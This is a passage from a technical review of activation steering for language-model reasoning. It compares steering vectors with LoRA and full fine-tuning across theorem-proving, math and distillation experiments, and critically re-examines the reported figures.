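| 6–10 | 16 | 13 |
| 10–15 | 10 | 11 |
| 15–30 | 15 | 13 |
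| more than 30 | 11 | 8 |
| Sum | 128 | 128 |

By this count, steering produced no net gain. The latest version also gives a "total" in brackets for each length. These totals sum to 162, which is 66.4% of 244, so the headline score evidently comes from them. Kirtania and Iyer don't define these totals.

One possible explanation is that the 162 counts every theorem proved at least once across several runs. For example, two runs that each proved 128 theorems, with 94 in common, would together have proved 162. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but the unsteered score of 48.2% also looks like an average over runs, since no whole number of theorems out of 244 gives that percentage (117 gives 48.0% and 118 gives 48.4%).

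If that is what happened, the comparison is unfair, because pooling raises the score of any prover that samples at random. In Wu and colleagues' results, best-first search without steering rose from 47.3% with one pass to 52.6% with four, but only to 59.4% with 256, so pooling repeated runs of the same unsteered search would probably not reach 66.4%. Runs with different steering settings, or a mixture of steered and unsteered runs, might differ more from each other and so prove more theorems in total.

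### Short proofs, long proofs and new failures

In the proof-length table, steering gained seven proofs with fewer than five steps and lost seven longer ones overall. Kirtania and Iyer suggest that informal reasoning becomes less reliable as a proof gets longer. Every step in a long proof must be consistent with the others, and a vague or misleading thought at any point can send the prover the wrong way.

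A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose steering makes the prover 25% more likely to start with the right approach but lowers its chance of getting each step right by 3%. Its chance of completing a 3-step proof then changes by a factor of 1.25 × 0.97³ ≈ 1.14, a gain of 14%. For a 20-step proof, the factor is 1.25 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.68, a loss of 32%. In this example, steering helps on proofs of up to seven steps and hurts on longer ones.

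There are other possible explanations. Most of the theorems this prover can prove have short proofs, so almost any improvement would show up mainly there. Wu and colleagues found that best-first search seldom reaches deep proofs. During their expert iteration, the proofs it found averaged 1.66 steps, against 4.44 for critic-guided search. The table also sorts theorems by the length of the proof the model found, and a theorem can have proofs of different lengths. If the steered prover found a 4-step proof where the unsteered one had needed 8, the theorem would move up a row even though both provers had proved it. A shift of seven proofs could also be due to chance.

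Kirtania and Iyer also plotted the results problem by problem. The steered model proved many theorems that the unsteered model had not, but it also failed on some that the unsteered model had proved. They suspect this is because the data used to create the steering vector may suit some kinds of theorem but mislead the prover on others.

Adding the same vector everywhere should have this effect. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so making an explanatory comment or an intermediate step more likely makes something else less likely. Some theorems need only one powerful automatic tactic. If steering cut the chance of drawing that tactic from 10% to 3% per attempt, the chance of finding it in 32 attempts would fall from 97% to 62%.

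Even without steering, random sampling produces new proofs and new failures, as the gains from extra passes show. Kirtania and Iyer say the base model could not have found the steered model's new proofs on its own. To support that, they would have to give the unsteered model many more attempts at the same theorems and show that it kept failing.

### What the steered proofs look like

Kirtania and Iyer report that steered proofs use the tactic `have` more often. This tactic states and proves an intermediate result, so frequent use would suggest that the prover is breaking problems into parts.

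Their main example is less convincing. The theorem concerns two functions, f(t) = t⁴ and g(t) = 5t² − 6, which are equal at x and y. Given that x² < y², the prover has to show that y² − x² = 1. The steered proof rearranges the equation for x into (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0, so x² is 2 or 3. It does the same for y, then rules out every combination except x² = 2 and y² = 3.

The printed text of the unsteered attempt contains this factorisation and the same four cases, although they describe it as failing to build on the factorisation. To get from the product to the cases, the steered proof uses the library lemma that if a product is zero, one of its factors is zero. The unsteered one checks whether x² − 2 is zero and, if it isn't, concludes that x² − 3 must be. The argument is the same, and the unsteered attempt uses `have` about as often. Steering did clearly add a comment in ordinary language before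 many of the steps.

Kirtania and Iyer say that some of these comments were wrong even though Lean accepted the proofs. In their example, the prover is given v = i · z, where all three are complex numbers, and has to prove that i = v/z. It replaces v with i · z and cancels z. They call this circular, but it is valid because the theorem gives z a nonzero value, so the example doesn't show a wrong thought leading to a correct proof. They did not check the thoughts systematically, so the study doesn't show whether better thoughts lead to more proofs.

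### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

There appears to be no published replication on newer provers. *INDIMATHBENCH* (Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares an author, could be mistaken for one. It introduces a benchmark of 312 problems from Indian mathematics olympiads, stated in Lean. An appendix credits activation steering with producing "near-miss" output that a person can repair with a few small corrections.

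The paper reports no steering experiment. To draft the Lean statements, Biyani and colleagues used 12 general-purpose models, including versions of GPT and Claude, whose hidden states outside researchers can't edit. They improved the drafts by giving the models library documentation and Lean's error messages. The example in the appendix is a theorem statement, without a proof, that GPT-5 drafted with two syntax errors. It shows that a nearly correct draft can save an expert time.

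The same paper tested two newer open-weight provers without steering. Given ten rounds of feedback from Lean, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 24 of the 312 theorems and the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 36. Both are about the size of the models that Kirtania and Iyer steered and have plenty of room for improvement on this benchmark.

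## What an added vector can and cannot change, and using both methods together

The simplest kind of steering differs from changing a model's parameters only in where researchers store the numbers, although they usually describe steering as leaving the parameters unchanged.

The last step of a feed-forward block multiplies a list of intermediate numbers m by an output matrix W_d. Some models then add a fixed list b, called a bias. If x′ is the state after attention, the layer's output is

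x″ = x′ + W_d m + b

Adding αv at every token gives

x″ + αv = x′ + W_d m + (b + αv)

A model with b + αv as its bias therefore computes exactly the same thing without any steering program. Many models have no biases, including 13 of the 18 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), but a developer can add a bias equal to αv. The code for *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), which trains vectors with reinforcement learning, stores each vector as an ordinary parameter of its layer.

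Adding a vector is equivalent to adding a bias only if the same vector is added at the same strength at every token, including those of the prompt. SEAL steers only at blank lines, so it has no equivalent bias. Neither do methods that compute a new edit for each hidden state.

The bias must also come last in the block. An appendix to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector with a bias that sits before a nonlinear function inside the block. That function can shrink or remove the bias's effect. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into 0, so adding a bias of 1 to −5 doesn't change its output.

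### Constant and input-dependent changes

A LoRA correction adds a different amount to each token. For example, suppose a correction multiplies the first entry of a two-number state by the direction (0, 1). It adds (0, 2) to the output for the state (2, 1) and (0, −1) for the state (−1, 3). A steering vector could supply the average of these, (0, 0.5). The remaining (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5) depend on the input, so no constant vector can supply both.

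Gröger and colleagues split real LoRA corrections in this way. They fine-tuned each model on 17 tasks with labelled answers, such as yes-or-no questions and text classification. They then replaced every correction with its average, so each corrected matrix added the same vector to every token. This kept 85% of LoRA's accuracy gain.

The input-dependent part can also produce most of the gain on these tasks by itself, rather than only the remaining 15%. Removing the average and keeping the rest preserved 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it preserved 84% and 75%. Results on labelled answers are weak evidence about long proofs, where the right change may vary from one step to the next.

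A constant vector can affect different inputs differently, because later layers combine it with different hidden states. But those layers must already be able to use it. Gröger and colleagues tested this on copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points early in its training. After 9 billion training tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a trained vector at each layer worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. The vector worked only once the model had learned enough about the scripts, whereas LoRA could make up for some of what the model had not yet learned.

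### Comparing an edit with new weights

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares the two methods inside the kind of feed-forward block that most current models use, the gated linear unit. For a hidden state h, the block computes

FFN(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and φ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of φ(W_g h) is a gate that scales the corresponding entry of W_u h.

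Suppose a program adds a small vector δ to h before it enters the block. Ignoring terms that involve δ more than once, the output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u δ)]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If training instead makes small changes ΔW_d, ΔW_g and ΔW_u to the three matrices, the output changes by

(ΔW_d) m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

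The bracketed parts have the same form, except that steering has W_g δ and W_u δ where fine-tuning has ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. The term (ΔW_d) m, which comes from changing how the block turns its intermediate numbers into an output, appears only in the fine-tuning formula.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of this term. Let all three weights be 1 and let φ be ReLU, so that the block outputs h² when h is positive. Steering that adds 0.1 to h raises the output by about 0.2 at h = 1 and 0.6 at h = 3. Raising W_d from 1 to 1.2 also raises the output by 0.2 at h = 1, but by 1.8 at h = 3. The steering vector that matches the weight change at h = 1 therefore produces only a third of its effect at h = 3.

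An edit that grows with the input, δ = 0.1h, would match both. Matching is much harder with thousands of numbers, because one rule for computing δ must reproduce the effect of the changes to all three matrices at every token. Adila and Cooper call a full match very hard, if not impossible, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier blog post on the same work.

Steering after the feed-forward block avoids this problem, since an edit there can add (ΔW_d) m directly. But an edit computed only from the block's output leaves out the state that bypasses the block. In a Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40% to 70% as large as the output of the whole layer. The researchers therefore steer after the whole layer, which they call post-block steering, and compute the edit from the sum of the feed-forward output and the state that bypasses it. The 40% to 70% figure compares sizes,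 so it doesn't measure how much of fine-tuning's effect is missed by steering after the feed-forward block.

Adding a constant vector v to the feed-forward output gives the same result as adding it to the sum. The location matters only when the edit depends on the state at that point.

### A function that needs both changes

The same paper gives a toy case in which neither steering nor fine-tuning is enough by itself. The model takes one number x and adds it to the output of a block, F(x) = ReLU(x), so the model outputs x + F(x). Suppose the goal is to output |x|, the absolute value of x, and fine-tuning can only rescale F's output. The table shows what each method can do at x = −2 and x = 3.

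| Method | Formula | x = −2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | x + F(x) | −2 | 6 |
| Constant vector of 4 | x + F(x) + 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Input-dependent steering | −(x + F(x)) | 2 | −6 |
| Fine-tuning | x + 0 · F(x) | −2 | 3 |
| Both | −(x − 2F(x)) | 2 | 3 |

Fine-tuning can't change the output at −2 because F is 0 there, and steering can only shift or rescale the whole sum. Together, the two methods give |x| for every input, because training changes F(x) to −2F(x) and steering reverses the sign of the sum.

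Fine-tuning no longer has this limit if it can also change the weights inside F. With F(x) = ReLU(−x), the formula x + 2F(x) gives |x| without steering. A real feed-forward block has thousands of such units, so full fine-tuning can do much more than the toy case suggests.

### Results with trained adapters

In their experiments, the researchers steer every layer with an edit that depends on the hidden state:

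h → h + W₂W₁h

The product W₂W₁ has the same form as a rank-8 LoRA correction, with W₂ producing the output, but it acts on the state after the whole layer. Both matrices are learned by gradient descent on the same examples used for fine-tuning. A version that learns only one constant vector per layer was also tested.

On average over six benchmarks, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The GSM8K accuracies, in per cent, were:

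| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapter | Trained constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.2 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 23.4 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.0 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 39.7 |

Constant vectors scored about 4 or 5 points lower than input-dependent ones on three of the four models, so adapting the vector to the input seems to help with word problems.

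On Qwen3-4B, LoRA beat adapters by 1.7 points on average, so the claim that adapters consistently beat LoRA is too strong. On Gemma, LoRA's average was a point lower, but only because of ListOps, a test of nested list operations where its scores varied widely between runs. LoRA was ahead on four of the other five benchmarks.

Some starting scores also look low. In a reinforcement learning test on GSM8K, the adapter raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 10.2% to 84.7%, while LoRA raised it to 81.5%. In the SEAL experiments, the same unmodified model scored 74.1%. The starting score here may be so much lower because answers were cut off at about 1,000 tokens. If so, both methods may mainly have taught the model to finish within that limit.

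These results don't show that a vector computed without training can match fine-tuning. The adapters learn from examples and adjust to each hidden state, while a training-free vector does neither. Gröger and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing constant vectors found in different ways. They tested nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input, and scored the model from 0 to 1 on how well it followed each one. Trained vectors averaged 0.68, while the best of three training-free methods reached 0.17, even though the researchers chose the vector's strength using 200 held-out instructions. Because all the vectors were constant, the gap comes from how the researchers found them.

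### Training weights and an adapter together

Steering and weight changes can do different things, so training both might work better than training either alone. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, training a LoRA correction and an adapter at the same time helped little, because both learned to push the hidden states in nearly the same directions. Early in training, both respond to the same errors, so both start by correcting the largest ones.

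The remedy is to stop the adapter from using directions that LoRA already uses. If V is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span LoRA's possible outputs, the training program replaces W₂ with

(I − VVᵀ)W₂

This removes the part of W₂ that lies along those directions. For example, if LoRA can only add multiples of (1, 0), an adapter output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

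The paper reports that joint training gains up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches the gap between joint training (88.5%) and rank-8 LoRA (84.7%) for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The adapter alone scored 86.2%, so joint training beat the better single method by 2.3 points. Rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the joint version, scored 88.4%.

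On GSM8K, joint training scored 0.6 points higher than rank-16 LoRA on Gemma, 0.5 higher on Qwen, and 0.1 lower on Llama. These differences are too small to show that combining the two kinds of change improves reasoning.

### Adding a vector only during fine-tuning

A vector can also influence which weights the model learns. During supervised fine-tuning, the model often has to imitate solutions written in a style it wouldn't use itself. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, the researchers add a vector that moves the model towards that style, train the weights with the vector in place, and then remove it:

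1. The model writes its own solution to each training problem.
2. The program records the average hidden state at a middle layer for that solution and for the reference solution.
3. Subtracting the first from the second gives a vector for the problem.
4. During fine-tuning, the program uses this vector to edit the hidden states of the answer tokens, while LoRA learns from the usual loss.
5. At test time, the model runs without the vector.

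In the main version, the program rotates each hidden state slightly toward the vector, keeping the hidden state's length the same. Another version averages the vectors over all problems and adds half of that average. The table compares the percentages for the main version and ordinary fine-tuning. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.1 → 64.1 | 24.6 → 27.2 | 47.0 → 45.6 |
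| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 → 80.2 | 43.2 → 47.4 | 64.8 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.1 → 84.6 | 44.8 → 47.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 → 61.8 | 25.0 → 27.4 | 48.2 → 48.6 |

The rise from 59.14% to 64.14% in the first row comes from a single training run. Over three runs, the averages were 58.8% and 62.8%, so the gain is closer to 4 points, still far more than the variation between runs. The vector's direction matters, since random vectors lowered the score to 54.8% and reversing the sign of the average vector lowered it to 54.6%.

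The gain from adding a vector also depends on the solutions used for training. When the same 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on solutions by Qwen3-4B-Instruct instead of GSM8K's own, it scored 74.8% without a vector, and adding one made no difference. On MATH, ordinary fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-8B, which wrote out long reasoning traces, reached only 18.1% over three runs, and the vector raised this to 33.5%. Solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 41.6% on MATH with no vector. The vector seems to help most when the training text suits the model badly, but switching to better-suited text can help more than adding a vector.

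### Why the same vector hurts at test time

Adding the average vector at test time to models that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy in all six combinations of model and data tested, by 2.3 to 14.7 points. The largest drop was on GSM8K, from 59.1% to 44.4%. Even the model that had trained with a vector did better without it at test time. The researchers didn't design the vector for use at test time, so these results aren't evidence against steering in general.

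A possible explanation is that the training loss pushes less on tokens that are already likely. Suppose the model gives the first word of a reference solution a probability of 10%. If adding the vector during training raises this to 60%, the push (1 minus the probability) falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Training then changes the weights less to match the reference's style, and other errors make up more of the gradient. Adding the vector again at test time brings back the style without improving the mathematics.

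The researchers found some support for this account. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the hidden states partly in the vector's direction, while training with the vector moved them almost perpendicular to it (a cosine of about −0.05). They leave a causal test to future work.

Experiments on personality traits come closer to such a test. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice while adding a vector for "evil", then removed the vector. The model's malice averaged 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 92 after ordinary fine-tuning. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

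They also measured the gradient along the "evil" direction. Ordinary training pushed hidden states further towards "evil", while training with the vector pushed them slightly back. Removing this part of the gradient weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the protection must have other causes too. The vector could also make the training text less likely overall while still protecting the model, which doesn't fit the idea that the vector just supplies what the weights would otherwise learn.

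The method can also block useful learning. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, 99% of the model's letters were capitals after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 51% were after training with the vector. Similarly, a vector meant to absorb a solution's style could absorb some of its mathematics.

### Programming tasks and different best layers

On programming tasks, imitating the reference program was often the wrong goal. Every program the model wrote that passed the tests differed in its text from the reference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction towards the references pointed partly away from the direction that separates passing programs from failing ones (cosine −0.45).

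The researchers then built a vector from passing and failing programs instead. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MBPP from 64.8% to 66.0%. That is about six more problems out of 500, which could be luck.

The best layer also differed between model families. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B both have 28 layers, and the researchers' rule put the vector at layer 15 in each. That was the best layer for Qwen on GSM8K, but adding the vector there slightly hurt Llama, which did best at layers 10 and 19 and gained only 1.2 points even there. The researchers found a good layer for both models with a short sweep, using a quarter of a pass over the data for each candidate layer and scoring on 500 held-out training problems.

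### Ranking wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Another method in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* uses a vector to score attempts, without adding it to any hidden state. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. The method computes the vector from the hidden states of correct and incorrect attempts, then scores each failed attempt by how far its hidden states lie along the vector's direction. It adds 0.1 times the standardised score to the attempt's advantage.

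For example, if four failed attempts have standardised scores of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, their advantages become 0.14, 0, 0 and −0.14. Training then makes the first attempt more likely even though its answer is wrong, on the assumption that it was closer to being right.

Over three runs on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the average from 77.6% to 78.1%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. A rival method that scores failed attempts by the model's uncertainty reached 78.6%. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest gain on a benchmark other than the one used for training, rising from 26.6% to 32.0% on MATH500 after training on GSM8K.

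### Steering the teacher instead of the student

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The student writes a solution from the question alone. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also has a reference solution in its prompt. At each position in the student's solution, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

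*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with this when the model already writes long reasoning traces. The student picks up the teacher's habit of citing its reference and starts to justify steps with an "example solution" it has never been given. The teacher also gives low probability to words like "wait" that begin a recheck, because it already has the answer, and this could teach the student to stop checking its work.

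They correct the teacher with two vectors made from reasoning traces on 64 questions kept out of training. They get the citing vector by contrasting passages where the teacher cites the reference after a recheck with passages where it doesn't. They get the reconsideration vector by contrasting sentences that open with words like "wait", "maybe" or "let me check" with other sentences. They subtract the citing vector from the teacher's hidden states at layer 22 and add the reconsideration vector. They set the strengths on held-out problems to keep the teacher's answer length and citation rate close to the original model's. They train the student with LoRA and never add a vector to its hidden states.

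The table gives average accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest. The numbers in brackets show how often the answers cited a reference.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary self-distillation | Random vector on the teacher | Steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 (14%) | 52.5 (67%) | 50.0 (71%) | 61.1 (13%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 (20%) | 58.9 (64%) | 60.0 (66%) | 66.1 (19%) |
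| OLMo-7B | 63.9 (21%) | 60.6 (32%) | 57.5 (29%) | 63.3 (13%) |

Ordinary self-distillation damaged all three models, and steering the teacher repaired most or all of the damage. There is much less evidence that steered self-distillation improves on the original models. On 90 problems with four answers each, Qwen3-4B's gain of 1.7 points is about 6 more correct answers out of 360. Qwen3-8B gained about 3 correct answers, and OLMo lost 2.

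The evidence is also stronger for the citing problem than for the rechecking problem. Ordinary self-distillation made Qwen3-4B cite references almost five times as often, but it used words like "wait" at nearly the same rate as before (13.9 per thousand tokens, up from 13.7). In a separate test on this model, each vector alone gave better results than ordinary self-distillation, but only the two together beat the original model.

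SEAL subtracts a reflection direction and Chen and colleagues' method adds one, yet both reportedly raised accuracy. Different length limits may partly explain why opposite changes both helped. SEAL was used on small models that often ran out of tokens while rechecking, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed up to 81,920 tokens per answer, enough for a useful recheck to finish. When they steered the original Qwen3-4B directly at test time, its average accuracy barely changed. Their vectors helped by correcting a bad teacher, which a model working on its own doesn't have.

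## What trained vectors reveal about fine-tuning

In several experiments, one trained vector per layer reproduced most or all of the gain from full fine-tuning with RL. Trained vectors have reproduced much less of what a model learns from SFT on another model's reasoning traces.

### One vector per layer

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* uses RL to train a vector at the end of every layer, with each vector starting at zero. A program rewards answers that have the correct result in a box.

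They first trained four models on GSM8K or MATH and compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same reward for all three methods. The table gives percentage accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same collection, averaged over eight answers to each of 500 test problems.

| Model and test | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
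| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

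The vectors came within 7 points of full fine-tuning in every row. On MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors beat full fine-tuning by 6.9 points, and LoRA beat it by 9.2. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters prevents overfitting. Alternatively, full fine-tuning may have needed better settings, since they acknowledge trying only a narrow range. In that case, matching it would show less about what vectors can do.

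They also say that LoRA always closes the gap the vectors leave, but on Llama-3.1-8B it stayed 2 to 3 points behind full fine-tuning on both tests.

Later experiments used harder training problems and more models. *Think small*, a poster on the project by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, reports averages over six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The last column, gap recovered, is the share of full fine-tuning's gain that the vectors reproduced.

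| Model | Before training | Vectors | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

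Only the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell clearly short. That model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so its vectors contain 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.0016% of the model's size. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* concludes that the millions of weights in a typical LoRA adapter are unnecessary for this kind of training.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives the results for two of the models on each benchmark. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent before training, with vectors, and after full fine-tuning.

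| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 18.9 / 30.0 | 10.0 / 11.1 / 8.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 / 17.8 / 13.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AMC | 45.8 / 63.3 / 64.2 | 27.5 / 35.0 / 36.7 |
| MATH500 | 52.2 / 79.8 / 79.6 | 52.5 / 57.6 / 57.6 |
| Minerva Math | 12.3 / 35.8 / 37.3 | 20.5 / 29.9 / 30.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 18.6 / 42.8 / 41.7 | 18.6 / 23.4 / 22.4 |

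Full fine-tuning and the trained vectors differ by less than 2.5 points everywhere except on Qwen's AIME scores. Full fine-tuning scored 11 points higher on one year's AIME, and the vectors scored 4.5 points higher on the other year's. Differences of roughly this size can be expected by chance on tests with 30 problems.

### What did the models have to learn?

Some of the scores before training are too low to reflect what the models can do. In the first table, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.6% of GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B solved 1.1%. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.9% and 45.6% for the same models. Those scores come from greedy decoding with a language model judging the answers, whereas the first table uses random sampling and counts only boxed answers.

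Much of the rise from 0.6% to 78.9% could therefore come from learning to box the answer and to avoid unlikely tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors recovered 94% of the gap if it is measured from 0.6%, and about 81% if it is measured from 51.9%. The second figure is rough because the tests differ, but it probably better reflects how much of the improvement in mathematics the vectors captured.

The follow-up shows how much sampling matters. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. All the trained versions used random sampling.

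| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, random sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Unmodified, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector (layer 16 in Qwen, layer 9 in Llama) | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Switching the unmodified model to greedy decoding closes 36% of the gap between the first and last rows for Qwen and 67% for Llama. RL makes a model's choices less random, so greedy decoding would give some of RL's gain under random sampling without any training.

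One well-placed vector closes nearly 90% of the distance in both models. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates this figure a little, but Qwen's neighbouring layers did almost as well, with layers 12 to 16 all scoring between 38% and 40%. Under greedy decoding, several single-layer vectors matched the full set. Sinii and colleagues infer that a single vector targets the right mechanism but can't by itself make the model's choices predictable enough.

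### A vector that mostly writes "To"

The vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret because no later layer processes it, so it directly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only this vector raised the average from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues found that the vector mainly raised the probability of one token, "To", at the start of the answer.

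They then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both random sampling and greedy decoding, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The word presumably makes the model begin with a sentence like "To solve this, we first find...", so it starts working through the problem. The unmodified model should score about 35% with this word and greedy decoding, compared with 43.8% for the fine-tuned model under sampling. A prompt and a decoding setting can thus account for roughly 70% of the apparent effect of RL.

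In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also makes the same tokens more likely later in the answer, where they don't help.

The vector at the second-to-last layer does more, although only one layer remains to process it. To trace its effect, Sinii and colleagues added it to separate parts of that last layer. In Qwen, adding it after the attention block kept more than half of its gain, so most of the gain came through the feed-forward block. The rest came through a single attention head and didn't depend on which tokens the head attended to. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that sum to 1, so a constant added to every token comes out as the same constant.

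The feed-forward block then turns this constant into different changes at different tokens. In one answer, it made "calculations" more likely at a point where the model would have written "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. It also made new lines and the symbol that starts a Python comment more likely. These changes affect how the model sets out its work and don't appear to add new mathematics.

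Vectors at earlier layers are harder to explain. Sinii and colleagues found that the change an early vector causes at later layers is almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, so training seems to find a different solution at each layer. For the all-layer version, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* lists the tokens closest to each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including programming terms at layer 2, words like "correctness" and "necessity" at layer 17, and "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. These lists are suggestive at best for early layers, since many later layers transform the vector before the model outputs a token.

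### Moving vectors between related models

If RL mainly strengthens what is already in the base model, vectors trained on one model might also work in a closely related model. Sinii and colleagues tested this by moving a complete set of vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. In the table, 100% would mean the transferred vectors helped as much as the model's own, and a negative number means they made performance worse.

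| Model receiving the vectors | From base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 94% | | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 36% | 21% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 55% | | −34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 32% | 5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | | 28% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 74% | | |

Vectors transferred best from the base model to its instruction-tuned versions, keeping 55% to 94% of the gain. Vectors transferred the other way kept only 28% to 38%. Sinii and colleagues conclude that later training largely preserves the useful directions. The results also fit a more modest reading, because a vector that gets a model to open with "To" or lay out its steps would probably help a related model too.

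### Copying an RL-trained model into vectors

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (September 2026), Cai, Cao and colleagues trained a teacher with RL, then trained vectors in the original model to imitate the teacher's next-token probabilities. They tested five models from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. One fixed vector per layer recovered more than 85% of the RL gain on most tasks. Most of these models could already write long reasoning traces, so the result concerns what RL adds to a model that can already reason well.

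The vectors did much worse when the teacher had not been trained with RL, and some of those runs collapsed. With teachers close to the student, full fine-tuning, LoRA and vectors all did about equally well. As the distance grew, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors.

A likely reason is that imitating a more distant teacher requires changes that vary more from token to token, while a constant vector can supply only their average.

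Fixed vectors also did worse near the model's output, where few layers remain to make their effect vary by token. Cai and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping each vector's direction fixed but letting its strength depend on the hidden state. This improved accuracy at all four late layers they tried, whereas adding the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary did not.

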